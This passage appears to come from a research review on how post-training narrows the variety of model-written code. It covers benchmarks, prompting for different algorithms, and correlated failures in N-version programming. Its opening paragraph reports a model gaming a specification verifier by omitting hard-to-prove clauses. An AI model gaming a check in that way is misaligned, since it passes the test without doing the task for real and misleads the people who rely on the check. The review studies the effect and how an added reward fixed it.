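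The verifier accepts trivial specifications, so a model rewarded for passing it learned to leave out the clauses that were hard to prove. As training went on, more specifications passed, but fewer were as strong as the reference. Adding a reward for matching or exceeding the reference's strength stopped this decline.

The verification reward may also discourage new specifications. With 128 attempts per program, the main model, trained with both rewards, wrote at least one new and meaningful postcondition for about 8% of programs. A variant trained without the verification reward did so for more than 17%, although its specifications passed the verifier somewhat less often. Theory predicts this kind of narrowing when rewards differ, because an ambitious clause risks losing a reward that a trivial one would earn.

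Yan and colleagues also tested a KL penalty and an entropy bonus, and report that together they reduce mode collapse. Most of the benefit came from the entropy bonus. With the KL penalty alone, taking more samples never beat the best of 16 samples from the fine-tuned model. With the entropy bonus, the model found a strong enough specification for more programs within 128 attempts, and adding the KL penalty helped slightly. Like any pass@k result, this is indirect evidence of variety. The bonus also made training unstable, and about 80% of outputs continued with unnecessary tokens after the program was complete, compared with about 1% after fine-tuning.

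### Other divergences and SQL queries

Li and colleagues, who blame reverse KL for lost diversity, tested their alternatives on one kind of code, SQL queries. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been post-trained, and first sampled eight queries per question. They used questions with at least six correct queries only for rehearsal, in which a forward KL or Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric relative of KL) keeps the model close to its original correct answers. They trained on the remaining questions with the ordinary reward and no penalty.

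| Training | Bird, single best guess | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting checkpoint) | 42.4% | 75.0% | 93.2% |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5% | 67.7% | 80.6% |
| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 80.6% |
| Forward KL with rehearsal | 60.4% | 71.6% | 85.7% |
| Jensen–Shannon with rehearsal | 62.8% | 72.4% | 84.1% |

The models trained on Bird, so Spider tests how well they handle unfamiliar databases. On Bird, forward and reverse KL gave almost the same pass@16, which gives little support to the idea that the direction of the divergence causes the loss. The rehearsal methods did better on Spider, but no method in the table recovered the starting pass@16 on either set. When Li and colleagues used every question for both rehearsal and reward, pass@16 reached 76.6% on Bird and 90.3% on Spider, but the accuracy of the single best guess on Bird fell to 57.4%.

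These scores measure which questions a model can still answer, not whether it writes different queries. Li and colleagues report that models trained without the rehearsal methods could still solve only about 85% of the questions they had previously been able to solve. Rehearsing correct answers could prevent that forgetting even if the model wrote the same query every time.

A later method, *DyJR* (2026), instead rehearses correct answers from the last eight training steps. To test directly whether different solutions survive, the researchers used supervised fine-tuning to teach a model five families of SQL solutions, each with its own identifying prefix. They then trained it with reinforcement learning and drew 32 answers per question. After ordinary GRPO, 95% of questions had answers from only one family. After training with rehearsal, 89% had answers from at least two. The narrowing under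 ordinary GRPO is the strongest in any of these code experiments, but the prefixes identify the families, and nobody checked that the queries that followed still used the corresponding methods. A short prefix may also be much easier to lose than a method that a model can start in many ways.

On ordinary programming problems, the same rehearsal method raised pass@16 from 25.5% to 27.2% on Code-Contest and from 30.9% to 31.8% on LiveCodeBench, another set of contest problems. Each comparison is based on a single run.

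### Varying the first token

Another way to protect uncommon solutions is to change the samples used for training. Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, take the model's 20 most likely first tokens, choose four at random with equal probability, and let the model complete two answers from each. The reward and the rest of the training stay the same. If a model writes code immediately, the first token can determine whether the program opens with an import, a function definition or code that reads input. When a model reasons before writing code, the first token is usually an ordinary word that opens the reasoning.

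Kim and No trained two already tuned models with a reward equal to the share of tests passed. Compared with ordinary GRPO, this improved both models' pass@1 and pass@8 on all three benchmarks. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct, the one that writes code immediately, pass@1 rose from 79.3% to 82.3% on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, but only from 10.2% to 10.8% on LiveCodeBench. They did not measure how varied the programs were.

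### Repositories and coding agents

The Python experiments all use short, self-contained problems, and the largest model in those on code diversity has 8 billion parameters. Le Bronnec and colleagues say it is unclear whether their results extend to projects with many files or to coding agents, which edit files, run tests and revise their work over many steps.

The results could differ in either direction. A change to an existing project has to use its data structures and follow its conventions, so there may be few sensible alternatives for any reward to remove. But an agent also chooses where to look and what to change, and training could narrow those choices even if the resulting code stays varied. If every attempt begins by editing the same wrong file, further attempts are of little use. JPlag scores on the final code would not detect this narrowing. Pass@k assumes independent samples,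 which an agent no longer produces when it revises its work after a failed test.

An experiment on agents could keep the design that Le Bronnec and colleagues used, training the same starting checkpoint with a correctness-only reward and with a pass@k reward. It would have to compare the code in successful attempts and also which files and functions those attempts changed. It would also need far more compute, because every update requires a group of complete attempts at each problem. The work on short Python problems alone took about 15,000 GPU hours.

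## Comparisons with human-written code

The training experiments compare a model with an earlier version of itself, which can show that its programs became less varied, but not whether they are more alike than the programs people write for the same task. Researchers can test this with programming contest problems, because hundreds of people may solve the same one and public datasets keep their correct solutions.

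### GPT-4 and Claude 3 on easy contest problems

*Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2024) reported the first large comparison of this kind. The researchers chose 100 problems from the easiest difficulty level on Codeforces, a programming contest site, and sampled 20 correct human-written Python solutions to each. GPT-4 attempted every problem 100 times and Claude 3 Sonnet 200 times, enough to get at least 20 correct programs per problem. The paper uses "generative monoculture" to mean that a model's answers cover a narrower range than the human answers it probably learned from, so the baseline is human work rather than a base model's output.

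To compare algorithms, Wu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 label each correct program from a list of ten broad types, such as sorting, greedy algorithms and dynamic programming, plus "others". They scored each pair of programs by the Jaccard index, the number of labels the two share divided by the number that at least one of them has. For example, a program labelled only "sorting" and one labelled "sorting" and "greedy" score 0.5. On most problems, GPT-4's solutions had very similar labels, while the human solutions covered a wider range. The labels are rough, however. When the researchers checked GPT-3.5's descriptions of 20 programs by hand, the algorithm labels got 2.5 out of 3, the lowest mark of the nine attributes.

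They also compared fingerprints, using a plagiarism detector based on winnowing. GPT-4's solutions to a problem shared a great deal of code. In one pair, nearly 80% of each program matched the other, and the two differed mainly in variable names. The human solutions scored zero on every problem, but some of the 20 people may still have used the same method. Two people can write the same short loop without sharing a passage long enough to count, especially when one of them squeezes a solution into as few characters as possible, as in one of the examples.

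GPT-4's code was less varied than the human code, but it passed the tests more than twice as often as the average human submission, although the human average includes the failed attempts that contestants make before they succeed. GPT-4's correct programs also tended to run faster and use less memory. Claude 3's solutions were similarly uniform but ran less efficiently than the human ones. A model's code may be uniform because the model repeatedly uses a good method, but Claude 3's results show that the repeated method can also be mediocre.

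Wu and colleagues conclude that RLHF harms diversity the most, but their evidence comes entirely from book reviews. They compared Llama 2 13B, a base model, with two models trained from it: Vicuna, which had only supervised fine-tuning, and Llama 2 Chat, which had supervised fine-tuning and then RLHF. They measured the share of books whose reviews were almost all positive (an average sentiment above 0.95). This share was 2.8% for human reviewers, 5.9% for the base model, 44.7% for Vicuna and 82.1% for Llama 2 Chat. They have no such comparison for code because the two open code models they tried, CodeLlama and StarCoder, failed to produce solutions, so the role of RLHF there is a conjecture. Even for reviews, the comparison is imprecise because Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat were fine-tuned on different examples, and because reviews that are all positive can still praise different things.

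### Twenty-four models against a pool of programmers

DivAlgo, Jangra and Muresan's benchmark, has ten times as many problems. They asked 24 models for 50 C++ solutions to each of 1,000 test problems, with a neutral prompt, a temperature of 0.8 and a top-p of 0.95. They kept the programs that passed the tests and used their tuned code embedding to compute a Vendi score for each problem.

The human solutions, about 27 per problem, had an average score of 14.27. The highest-scoring model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, reached only 4.84, although it produced more correct programs per problem, about 43. The other models scored between 2.4 and 4.8.

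Dividing 4.84 by 14.27 gives 34%, but the paper's abstract gives the best model's diversity as about 31% of human diversity. Jangra and Muresan don't explain the difference. The 31% most likely comes from a second version of the scores, for which they drew equal numbers of model and human programs for each problem. With about 25 programs on each side, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 4.18 and people scored 13.29, which gives 31%. This figure is fairer because the Vendi score grows with the number of programs.

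However, the percentages are not comparable between models even with equal numbers, because weaker models have fewer correct programs to compare and the human score drops sharply in small sets.

| Model | Problems with at least two correct programs | Programs compared per problem | Model's score | Human score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 945 | 24.7 | 4.18 | 13.29 | 31% |
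| Phi-4 | 618 | 18.5 | 3.22 | 8.79 | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 175 | 11.5 | 3.54 | 5.20 | 68% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 49 | 7.8 | 3.04 | 3.59 | 85% |

Programs from Qwen2.5 0.5B, a tiny model that fails more than 99% of the time, appear almost as varied as those written by people. But with about eight programs per problem, a set can hardly score much above 3, so the ratio reflects the number of programs more than the model.

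The gap also depends on the measure, so Gemini 3.8 Flash can have about a fifth, a third or half of human diversity. By mean pairwise distance, which doesn't grow with the number of programs, it has 47% of human diversity with the tuned embedding (0.175 against 0.374) and 21% with dependency graphs (0.046 against 0.215).

### How much of the gap is about algorithms

Jangra and Muresan kept only problems that people had solved in different ways, but this probably inflates the gap less than it might seem to. Of the 9,193 problems with enough correct submissions, 7,623 (83%) met this criterion, so people normally use more than one approach on contest problems.

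The choice of human solutions could matter more. The source dataset has an average of 176 correct C++ submissions per problem, while the reference pool has about 27, and Jangra and Muresan do not clearly explain how they chose them. When they searched for pairs of different solutions, they repeatedly picked the program farthest from those already picked, in both the embedding and the dependency graphs, and added only five random programs per problem. If the reference pool came from that search, it is more varied than a random sample of submissions, and every ratio in the table is too low.

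The comparison is also between many people and one model. The 27 human submissions presumably come from about 27 programmers with different training and habits. One programmer solving the same problem 27 times would probably repeat a few methods too, though nobody has measured how many. The comparison is therefore suited to estimating how much variety would disappear if everyone took their code from one model, but it cannot show that a model has a smaller repertoire than a single programmer.

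The embedding, which is only moderately good at ranking pairs by method, raises a further doubt. A set of 27 programs can reach a Vendi score of 14.27 only if their average similarity is below 0.4. The same embedding gave an average similarity of 0.65 to textbook pairs that use different algorithms, such as quicksort and bubble sort, and 27 programs that all differed by that much would score only about 5.7. By this measure, human solutions to one contest problem are much less alike than textbook programs that use different algorithms. The two sets of programs are hardly equivalent (long C++ submissions and short Python examples), but the embedding probably also picks up personal style, such as the macros and prepared code that contestants paste into their submissions, and models have less of that style to vary.

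Part of the gap may also come from the sampling settings, since a temperature of 0.8 and a top-p of 0.95 both slightly reduce the variety of a model's output.

The gap remains when Jangra and Muresan measure coverage, which uses method labels instead of the embedding. On problems whose two reference solutions belong to different paradigms (dynamic programming and a greedy method, for example), sets of ten other human solutions matched both references 70% of the time. Sets of ten programs from Gemma 4 31B, one of the better models, did so 28% of the time. Style should affect these labels much less than it affects the embedding, so models probably do use fewer approaches than a group of people.

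DivAlgo cannot show whether post-training caused the shortfall. It does not compare any of the 24 models with its own base model, so the shortfall could have arisen in pretraining.

### Missing methods and rare ones

If 2% of a model's correct programs use a particular method, that method will be missing from 82% of sets of ten correct programs and 36% of sets of 50. Varying the request can help distinguish a rare method from a lost one.

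Jangra and Muresan tried several ways to get more varied programs from three open models. The simplest was changing the temperature. They also tried verbalized sampling, which Zhang and colleagues proposed for prose. It asks for several answers in one reply, along with their probabilities. The idea is that a model asked for one answer tends to give the most typical one, but a list has to include others. In the DivAlgo version, each request asks for five programs. The last method, iterative generation, starts with the neutral prompt, then shows the model its earlier solutions and asks for one that uses a fundamentally different algorithm. Each chain has five rounds, so ten chains give 50 programs.

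The table shows the results for Gemma 4 31B, the strongest of the three. The Vendi scores use equal numbers of model and human programs. The coverage figures use ten programs per problem and include only problems where the two human solutions differ in paradigm.

| Request | Programs that pass | Vendi score | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, temperature 0.2 | 76.9% | 3.42 | – |
| Neutral, temperature 0.8 | 76.8% | 4.14 | 28% |
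| Neutral, temperature 1.2 | 76.4% | 4.58 | – |
| Verbalized sampling | 73.0% | 7.45 | 50% |
| Iterative generation | 74.2% | 8.83 | 61% |
| Labels of the two human methods | – | – | 47% |
| People | – | 13.0 to 13.3 | 70% |

Changing the temperature had little effect, consistent with Wu and colleagues' earlier finding that neither a higher temperature nor a higher top-p closed the gap. Asking for a different solution more than doubled the Vendi score and lowered accuracy by less than three percentage points. On the 412 problems with at least 25 correct human programs and 25 correct generated ones, iterative generation reached 70.5% of the human score.

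In the coverage test, Gemma with iterative generation found both human approaches in 61% of cases, not far below the 70% for other people's solutions. So for differences as large as a change of paradigm, Gemma could produce most of the missing methods but hardly ever did with the neutral prompt.

Iterative generation fell short of people on finer differences. When the two human solutions shared a paradigm but differed in technique, it reached 38%, compared with 59% for people. When they differed only in data structure, it reached 23%, compared with 80%. This last gap may be less serious than it looks, because the labels in Jangra and Muresan's examples include both "array" and "vector" (C++'s resizable array). A model that always uses vectors would miss an array solution even if its algorithm were the same, and many programmers would consider that difference a matter of convention.

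Mean distances show a similar result. With iterative generation, Gemma's mean distance reached 82% of the human figure when measured with the embedding, but only 39% when measured with dependency graphs. The gap that remains after prompting seems to be more in how code is structured than in which methods are chosen, although the same pattern would appear if the human solutions had been picked for having distant graphs.

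Weaker models gained less. Phi-4's coverage stayed at 25% when iterative generation replaced the neutral prompt, and its pass rate fell from 31% to 24%. Phi-4 may not have learned the other methods, or it may have learned them but implement them incorrectly. Measures that count only correct programs cannot distinguish these cases, but someone who needs a working program is no better off in either.

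### Naming a method and forbidding one

Naming an approach in the prompt makes a model more likely to use it, but usually isn't enough when the approach isn't the model's default. Jangra and Muresan identified which of two human approaches a model used by default, then requested each one by adding its labels to the prompt, such as "greedy", "prefix sum" and "vector". When they requested the default approach, the overlap with its paradigm labels rose from 91.5% to 93.8%. When they requested the other approach, the overlap rose from 15.4% to 34.7%.

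Narula, Rafique and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Invisible Lottery*, had far more success. They sent three models a total of 120 requests, each naming a specific algorithm for one of three textbook tasks. All 120 programs passed the tests, and 118 of them (98.3%) used the requested algorithm. In the other two, GPT-5 wrote a tree traversal with an explicit stack instead of Morris traversal, a rarely used method that needs almost no extra memory. Under a strict comparison of labels, only 60.8% of the programs matched the request, mostly because the prompt and the classifier described algorithms at different levels of detail. For example, the prompt asked for "dynamic programming" and the classifier reported a particular form of it.

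The difference between 98% and 35% probably comes from what the prompts contained. "Morris traversal" names a complete procedure that a model may have seen many times, while "Greedy, prefix sum, vector" names a family of solutions, and the model must find the one that works for an unfamiliar problem. Gemma's iterative generation beat the labels on two of the three kinds of difference, although Jangra and Muresan treat the labels as an upper bound on what models can do. A model that fails to follow three labels may still know the method.

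*Benchmarking Language Model Creativity* (Lu et al., 2024) uses the opposite approach, denial prompting, which rules methods out. After a model solves a problem, a second prompt lists the techniques in its solution, and the next request forbids techniques from that list. The procedure repeats, so the constraints build up. In the duplicate-checking example, forbidding hash sets would push a model towards sorting or nested loops. But Jangra and Muresan point out that some of the listed techniques are syntax, such as a while loop or a break statement. A model that may not use a `for` loop can write the same hash-set method with `while`. Denial prompting can therefore force programs to look different without showing that the model has found another algorithm. The problems are also among the easiest on Codeforces. Success is thus weaker evidence that a model has kept a method than a correct answer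 to a request for a specific one, such as Morris traversal.

### Cues that nobody meant as instructions

Programmers rarely send a neutral prompt. Coding assistants also receive file names, import statements, project descriptions and instructions about their role. Narula and colleagues tested how such context changes the choice of algorithm. They added one cue at a time to the prompts for their 11 tasks, in 46,535 runs across 15 model configurations.

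Prompt cues relevant to the task had large effects. For tree traversal, 89% of solutions were recursive when the prompt stressed readability and 0% when it stressed memory. On one HumanEval problem, which asks for the prime numbers below a limit, Claude used the sieve of Eratosthenes in all five runs when the prompt mentioned performance, and trial division in all five when it mentioned readability. Every program passed its tests. Claude's output looks completely collapsed under either prompt alone, but Claude can clearly use both methods.

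Some cues, such as team names, project codenames and colour themes, were irrelevant to the task. To measure their effect, Narula and colleagues calculated the share of programs using each algorithm, then took the largest difference between any two cues of the same type. This difference averaged 26 percentage points for irrelevant cues and 67 for meaningful ones.

Irrelevant words probably do sway the choice in some cases, but by less than 26 points on average. The median was zero, so in at least half the cases the irrelevant cues changed nothing. Each share comes from only five runs, so one unusual program moves it by 20 points, and the 15-point threshold that Narula and colleagues set for a real effect counts any change at all. Models also vary between runs even with the same cue. At temperature 0, 16.5% of the combinations of model, task and cue gave more than one algorithm over repeated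 runs. Taking the largest difference among several cues turns some of that inconsistency into an apparent effect.

More surprisingly, an irrelevant cue often narrowed the choice. When the task was to compute Fibonacci numbers, one simple method saved memory by storing only the last two values. Without a cue, 35% of programs used this method, compared with 68% to 84% with various meaningless cues. If this is common, experiments with bare prompts overstate the variety that users get, because real prompts nearly always contain names and other context. But context can also increase variety across users, since one user's project may stress speed and another's memory, and the same model can give them different algorithms. Taking fifty samples from one prompt does not measure either of these effects.

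### Whether different models choose the same algorithm

Using several models is another way to look for missing methods. Jangra and Muresan report that Lee and colleagues found more distinct algorithms when they mixed programs from different models or raised the temperature.

DivAlgo partly supports this. When Jangra and Muresan pooled the programs of all 24 models and sampled as many as there were human solutions, the Vendi score was 6.69. The best single model at matched sizes scored 4.32, so pooling added about 55%. But one model with iterative generation scored 8.83, so changing the prompt raised the score more than adding 23 models did. Pooling three models that had all used the diversity prompts gave 9.53, only 0.70 more than the best of the three, and required three times as much generation. Some of the gain from pooling may be stylistic, since models from different developers format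 and organise code differently.

The gain is modest partly because models tend to favour the same approach. For each problem, Jangra and Muresan compared the strength of a model's preference for one of two human solutions with that solution's popularity among people, and the correlation averaged 0.70. They infer that the models share a preference that pooling cannot overcome.

Together with the low Vendi scores, the correlation suggests that models concentrate on the methods most people already use. The correlation alone doesn't show narrowing, because a model that used every method exactly as often as people do would have a correlation of 1 and lose no diversity. Reinforcement learning could cause this concentration, since its updates favour methods that were already common. Pretraining on the same public solutions, where the popular method appears most often, could also cause it.

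The agreement also weakens when the prompt includes context. When Narula and colleagues told models to act as a computer science professor and compute Fibonacci numbers, Claude Sonnet 4 used matrix exponentiation, a fast but intricate method, and passed every test. Gemini 3 Flash used plain recursion, which is slow but also passed. GPT-5 tried matrix exponentiation in four of five runs and failed in all five, although it wrote the algorithm correctly in all five runs when the prompt named it.

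## What uniform code does to testing and redundancy

Programs that use the same method may also contain the same mistakes. This matters for any technique that catches errors by looking for disagreements between programs. The oldest is N-version programming. Several teams independently write a program from the same specification, a computer runs all N versions on every input, and a voter picks the output that most of them produce. With three versions, two correct programs outvote a faulty one.

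A system that runs two versions of a program can detect when they disagree, but it cannot tell which one is right. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes wing controls on the Airbus A310 that disconnect when two programs' outputs differ too much, and a Swedish railway system that turns its signals red. For a long time, the cost of writing everything several times limited the technique to safety-critical systems. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with many versions again because language models have made programs cheap to produce.

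### The Knight and Leveson experiment

If two programs each fail on 1% of inputs and their failures are independent, both fail on only 0.01%. Knight and Leveson tested the assumption of independence in an experiment published in 1986. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a Pascal program for the same anti-missile system. The program reads simulated radar points, checks 15 mostly geometric conditions, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on one million random inputs. A program failed a test if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a trusted reference program.

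Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst succeeded on 99% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 126 such tests, given each program's failure rate, or a tenth as many. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some of these programs shared faults. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when precision is limited. More than one student, when checking whether three points lie on a line, accounted for an angle of zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities, so having the same teachers doesn't explain them.

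Knight and Leveson limit their conclusion to the one application they tested. They add that N-version programming may still improve reliability, but by less than it would if the versions failed independently.

### Why separate programs fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain how such failures can arise without any contact between programmers. Take all the programs that people might write for a task, and let θ(x) be the share of them that fail on input x. A random program fails on a random input with probability E[θ], the average of θ over the inputs. Two programs chosen independently both fail on input x with probability θ(x)², so

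$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

Independence predicts only the first term. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose 2% of inputs are hard, half of all programs fail on each of them, and no program fails on anything else. A program then fails on 1% of inputs on average. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.01% of inputs. The actual rate is 0.02 × 0.5², or 0.5%, fifty times higher. The table compares this case with three others in which single programs are just as reliable.

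| Where programs fail | One program | Both of two | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of programs fail on every input | 1% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| 10% fail on a hard 10% of inputs | 1% | 0.1% | 0.28% |
| 50% fail on a hard 2% of inputs | 1% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 80% fail on a hard 1.25% of inputs | 1% | 0.8% | 1.12% |

Majority voting lowers the failure rate on inputs where fewer than half of the programs fail and raises it where more than half fail. Even mild variation in difficulty between inputs increases the number of versions needed for a given reliability. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical examples, no input causes more than 10% of programs to fail, and the average failure rate is 0.02%. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion would take 17 versions, compared with five if the programs failed independently.

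The same model applies to samples from a language model if θ(x) is the share of its programs that fail on x. In the duplicate-checking example, suppose the task allows any list, 1% of inputs mix numbers with strings, and another 1% are lists of lists. Hash sets fail on the lists of lists, sorting fails on the mixed lists, and nested loops fail on neither. Three hash-set programs all fail on the same 1% of inputs, so a majority vote among them fails on that 1% too. With three programs drawn at random from the 6:3:1 mixture, the vote fails on 0.86% of inputs, hardly better than the 0.9% for a single program. But with one program of each kind, the vote is always correct, because no more than one of them fails on any input.

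Nearly all the benefit here comes from picking different methods on purpose, and keeping the 6:3:1 mixture helps little by itself. For redundancy, whether a model can still write nested loops when asked may therefore matter more than how often it writes them unprompted.

### Coding agents repeat the experiment

The following experiments with language models show how model-written code fails. They don't show whether post-training made the failures more alike, because none of them compares a base model with its own post-trained version.

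In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's original specification to five coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI Codex. They combined the agents with 23 models and three programming languages (Pascal, Python and Rust) to produce 69 programs. They then ran the 48 programs that passed the 200 acceptance tests on a million random inputs.

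At least two of the 48 programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. This excess is smaller than the tenfold excess among the students' programs, but joint failures still affected many programs at once. For the average group of three programs, the majority vote failed on 131 inputs, almost a third of those 429. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

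Voting in groups of three reduced failures by about two thirds from the single-program average of 387. If the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed less than once in the million tests. Ron and colleagues report that 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed, and call their results the strongest evidence so far that the approach is useful. But two flawless programs always outvote a third, so flawless programs rather than variety explain why some of those groups never failed.

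### Twelve models on 224 contest problems

A single specification cannot show whether correlated failure is common. In July 2026, Nogueira and colleagues published a study of 224 programming-contest problems and twelve models, from GPT-4.1-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 to small open models such as Qwen2.5-Coder 7B. At a temperature of 0.6, each model wrote five programs per problem in each of five languages (Python, C++, Java, C and Rust) and with each of three prompts: a plain one, one asking for step-by-step reasoning, and one asking for an unconventional solution. The researchers left out problems that nearly all or hardly any programs solved, and discarded the 41% of programs that failed three basic tests.

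Nogueira and colleagues measured correlated failure with the overlap score described earlier, which averages zero when failures are independent. The score averaged 2.04 on ordinary inputs, where 66% of pairs overlapped significantly more than chance would predict, and 3.39 on edge cases, such as the largest allowed input. They conclude that failures become more aligned on difficult inputs, but the score also depends on the number of tests. Two programs that fail the same tests score √(T − 1) for T tests. That is 3 for ten tests and about 4.5 for 21 tests, and 21 is roughly the average number of edge cases. Much of the rise may therefore come from the larger test sets.

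Two programs from the same model overlapped more than two from different models, by 0.36 points on ordinary inputs and 0.78 on edge cases. Most of the overlap therefore remains when the models differ. Some inputs are hard for all the models, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Pairs of models ranged from 0.80 for GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash to 2.40 for Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-V2. Changing the prompt made almost no difference.

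The researchers then simulated majority votes, counting a problem as solved only if the majority passed every test. The average success rate rose from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 with three programs voting and 0.91 with five. The table compares these gains with those expected if the programs failed independently.

| What the programs share or vary | Three programs, shared | Three programs, varied | Five programs, shared | Five programs, varied |
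|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Language | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Mixing models helped most, but no combination beat the best single model. GPT-OSS alone solved 0.98 of its cases, and its strongest pairing, with GPT-4.1-mini, reached 0.97. When only one improvement is possible, switching to a better model usually makes more sense than adding versions of a weaker one.

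Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 partly correct programs by hand. On one problem about connections in a grid, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault of relying on totals, such as the grid's dimensions, and ignoring how the values were arranged. On another problem, many programs used a slow loop instead of a direct formula, and all of them timed out on the same large inputs.

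### Pairs of programs from models and people

In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) compared model-written programs with contest submissions that predate language models. They used 14 models (five commercial and nine open), four languages (C, C++, Java and Pascal) and, where a model allowed it, five temperatures from 0.5 to 1.5. The three tasks were small number problems: finding the longest run of a simple arithmetic procedure over a range of starting numbers (3n+1), checking whether one number divides the factorial of another (Factovisors), and finding the prime factors of a factorial (Factors and Factorials).

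Almeida and colleagues counted a pair of programs as failing only when both failed on the same input. The improvement factor is the average failure rate of a single program divided by the average failure rate of a pair. If failures were independent, it would equal one divided by the single-program failure rate. To compare sources at equal reliability, they discarded the least reliable programs until each pool had the same average failure rate.

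| Task and failure rate of one program | Independence | Two human programs | Two model programs | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3n+1, 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 168 | 3,345 | 6,342 |
| Factovisors, 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 212 | 119 | 407 |

Almeida and colleagues recommend pairing a human program with a model's. These pairs did best in nearly all their comparisons, and in some pools failures overlapped even less than independence predicts. An extension of Eckhardt and Lee's model by Littlewood and Miller explains how this is possible. For programs from two sources, A and B, the variance becomes a covariance:

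$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

The covariance is negative if inputs that are hard for one source tend to be easy for the other. On 3n+1, about 43% of human programs failed on each of 3,725 inputs, compared with about 2.5% of commercial models' programs. Each test gives the two ends of a range, and the larger number comes first in exactly 3,725 of the 5,000 tests. Many contestants probably assumed that the smaller number comes first.

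The very large improvement factors are less informative than they look. On Factors and Factorials, at a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, the factor was 2,093 for human programs and 1,206 for model programs. The complete pools contain 2,091 flawless human programs and 1,205 flawless model programs. If a program may be paired with itself, adding two faulty human programs that fail on different tests, or one faulty model program, gives exactly the reported factors. The factor then reflects the size of the pool, not whether different programs share faults. Pairs with one program from each source can't contain the same program twice, so part of their advantage may also be an artefact, especially when the pools are small.

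The study also reports large gains from mixing languages. At a failure rate of 1 in 20,000 on 3n+1, pairing a model's C++ program with a model's Java program gave a factor of 44,378, compared with 4,790 for two random model programs. Nogueira and colleagues found only a modest benefit. Their result is the better guide to ordinary contest problems because it rests on 224 tasks, whereas a pool as reliable as the one for 3n+1 has only a few kinds of fault left.

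At higher temperatures, programs' failures overlapped less on 3n+1 and Factovisors, but fewer programs were usable. On Factovisors, the number of usable programs fell from 3,723 at a temperature of 0.5 to 1,964 at 1.5. When a model's program was paired with a human's, the model's temperature made no difference to the overlap.

### Whether varied structure predicts independent failure

Some of Nogueira and colleagues' averages suggest that programs with more similar code share more failures. Two C++ programs from the same model had an average CodeBLEU similarity of 0.76, compared with 0.55 for two from different models, and programs from the same model also had more failures in common. Changing the prompt had little effect on either similarity or shared failures. Stronger models wrote code that was less like other models' code, and their failures overlapped less too.

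Python does not fit this pattern. Its programs were the least alike, with an average CodeBLEU of 0.41 (C++ had 0.58), but their failures were the most correlated of any language, at 2.34. Nogueira and colleagues suggest that Python programmers can write the same thing in many ways while relying on the same high-level libraries. These comparisons also use group averages, so a more direct test would check whether, among pairs of programs from one model in one language, those with less similar code share fewer failures.

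Program variants that differ only in structure can still protect against faults outside the program. Nogueira and colleagues mention Galápagos, a system that uses a language model to write variants of one program as a defence against compiler bugs. A compiler may mistranslate one way of writing a loop and handle another correctly, even if both use the same algorithm. But an error that comes from misreading the specification can remain in every variant.

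### What post-training might change

Post-training could make failures more correlated and still make a redundant system more reliable. Suppose a base model's programs each fail on a random 10% of inputs, while the post-trained model's programs each fail on a random half of a hard 2% of inputs. The failure rate of a single program drops from 10% to 1%, and that of a three-way vote drops from 2.8% to 1%. But when one program fails, the chance that a second fails on the same input rises from 10% to 50%. After post-training, the system fails less often, but voting no longer makes it more reliable than a single program.

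Testing this would require sampling many programs from each checkpoint of one model and running them all on the same inputs. Researchers could then estimate θ(x) before and after each training stage and report its average and variance separately. The change in the average would show how many errors training removed, and the change in the variance would show whether the remaining errors had become more concentrated.

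### Choosing by majority and comparing outputs

Programmers can choose among several samples even when they have no tests with known answers. They run all the programs on the same inputs, group those that produce the same outputs, and keep one from the largest group. The correct programs need only be the largest group, whereas in the votes that Nogueira and colleagues simulated, more than half of the programs had to be right.

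Voting among programs works better when their errors differ. If four of ten programs are correct, they win the vote when the other six each give a different wrong answer, but lose when all six make the same mistake. Voting can therefore become less accurate when a model's errors grow more alike, even if its pass rate stays the same. The closest evidence is the vote among programs from one model, which achieved only about a quarter of the gain possible if their errors had been independent.

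Comparing two implementations to find bugs has a similar weakness. As Knight and Leveson describe it, the argument for this method is that working out the correct output for thousands of test inputs is expensive, so testers run two versions and investigate only where they disagree. In the example where 2% of inputs are hard, whenever one program fails, the other also fails half the time. If both give the same wrong output, the comparison misses half of each program's failures, whereas it would miss 1% if the programs failed independently.

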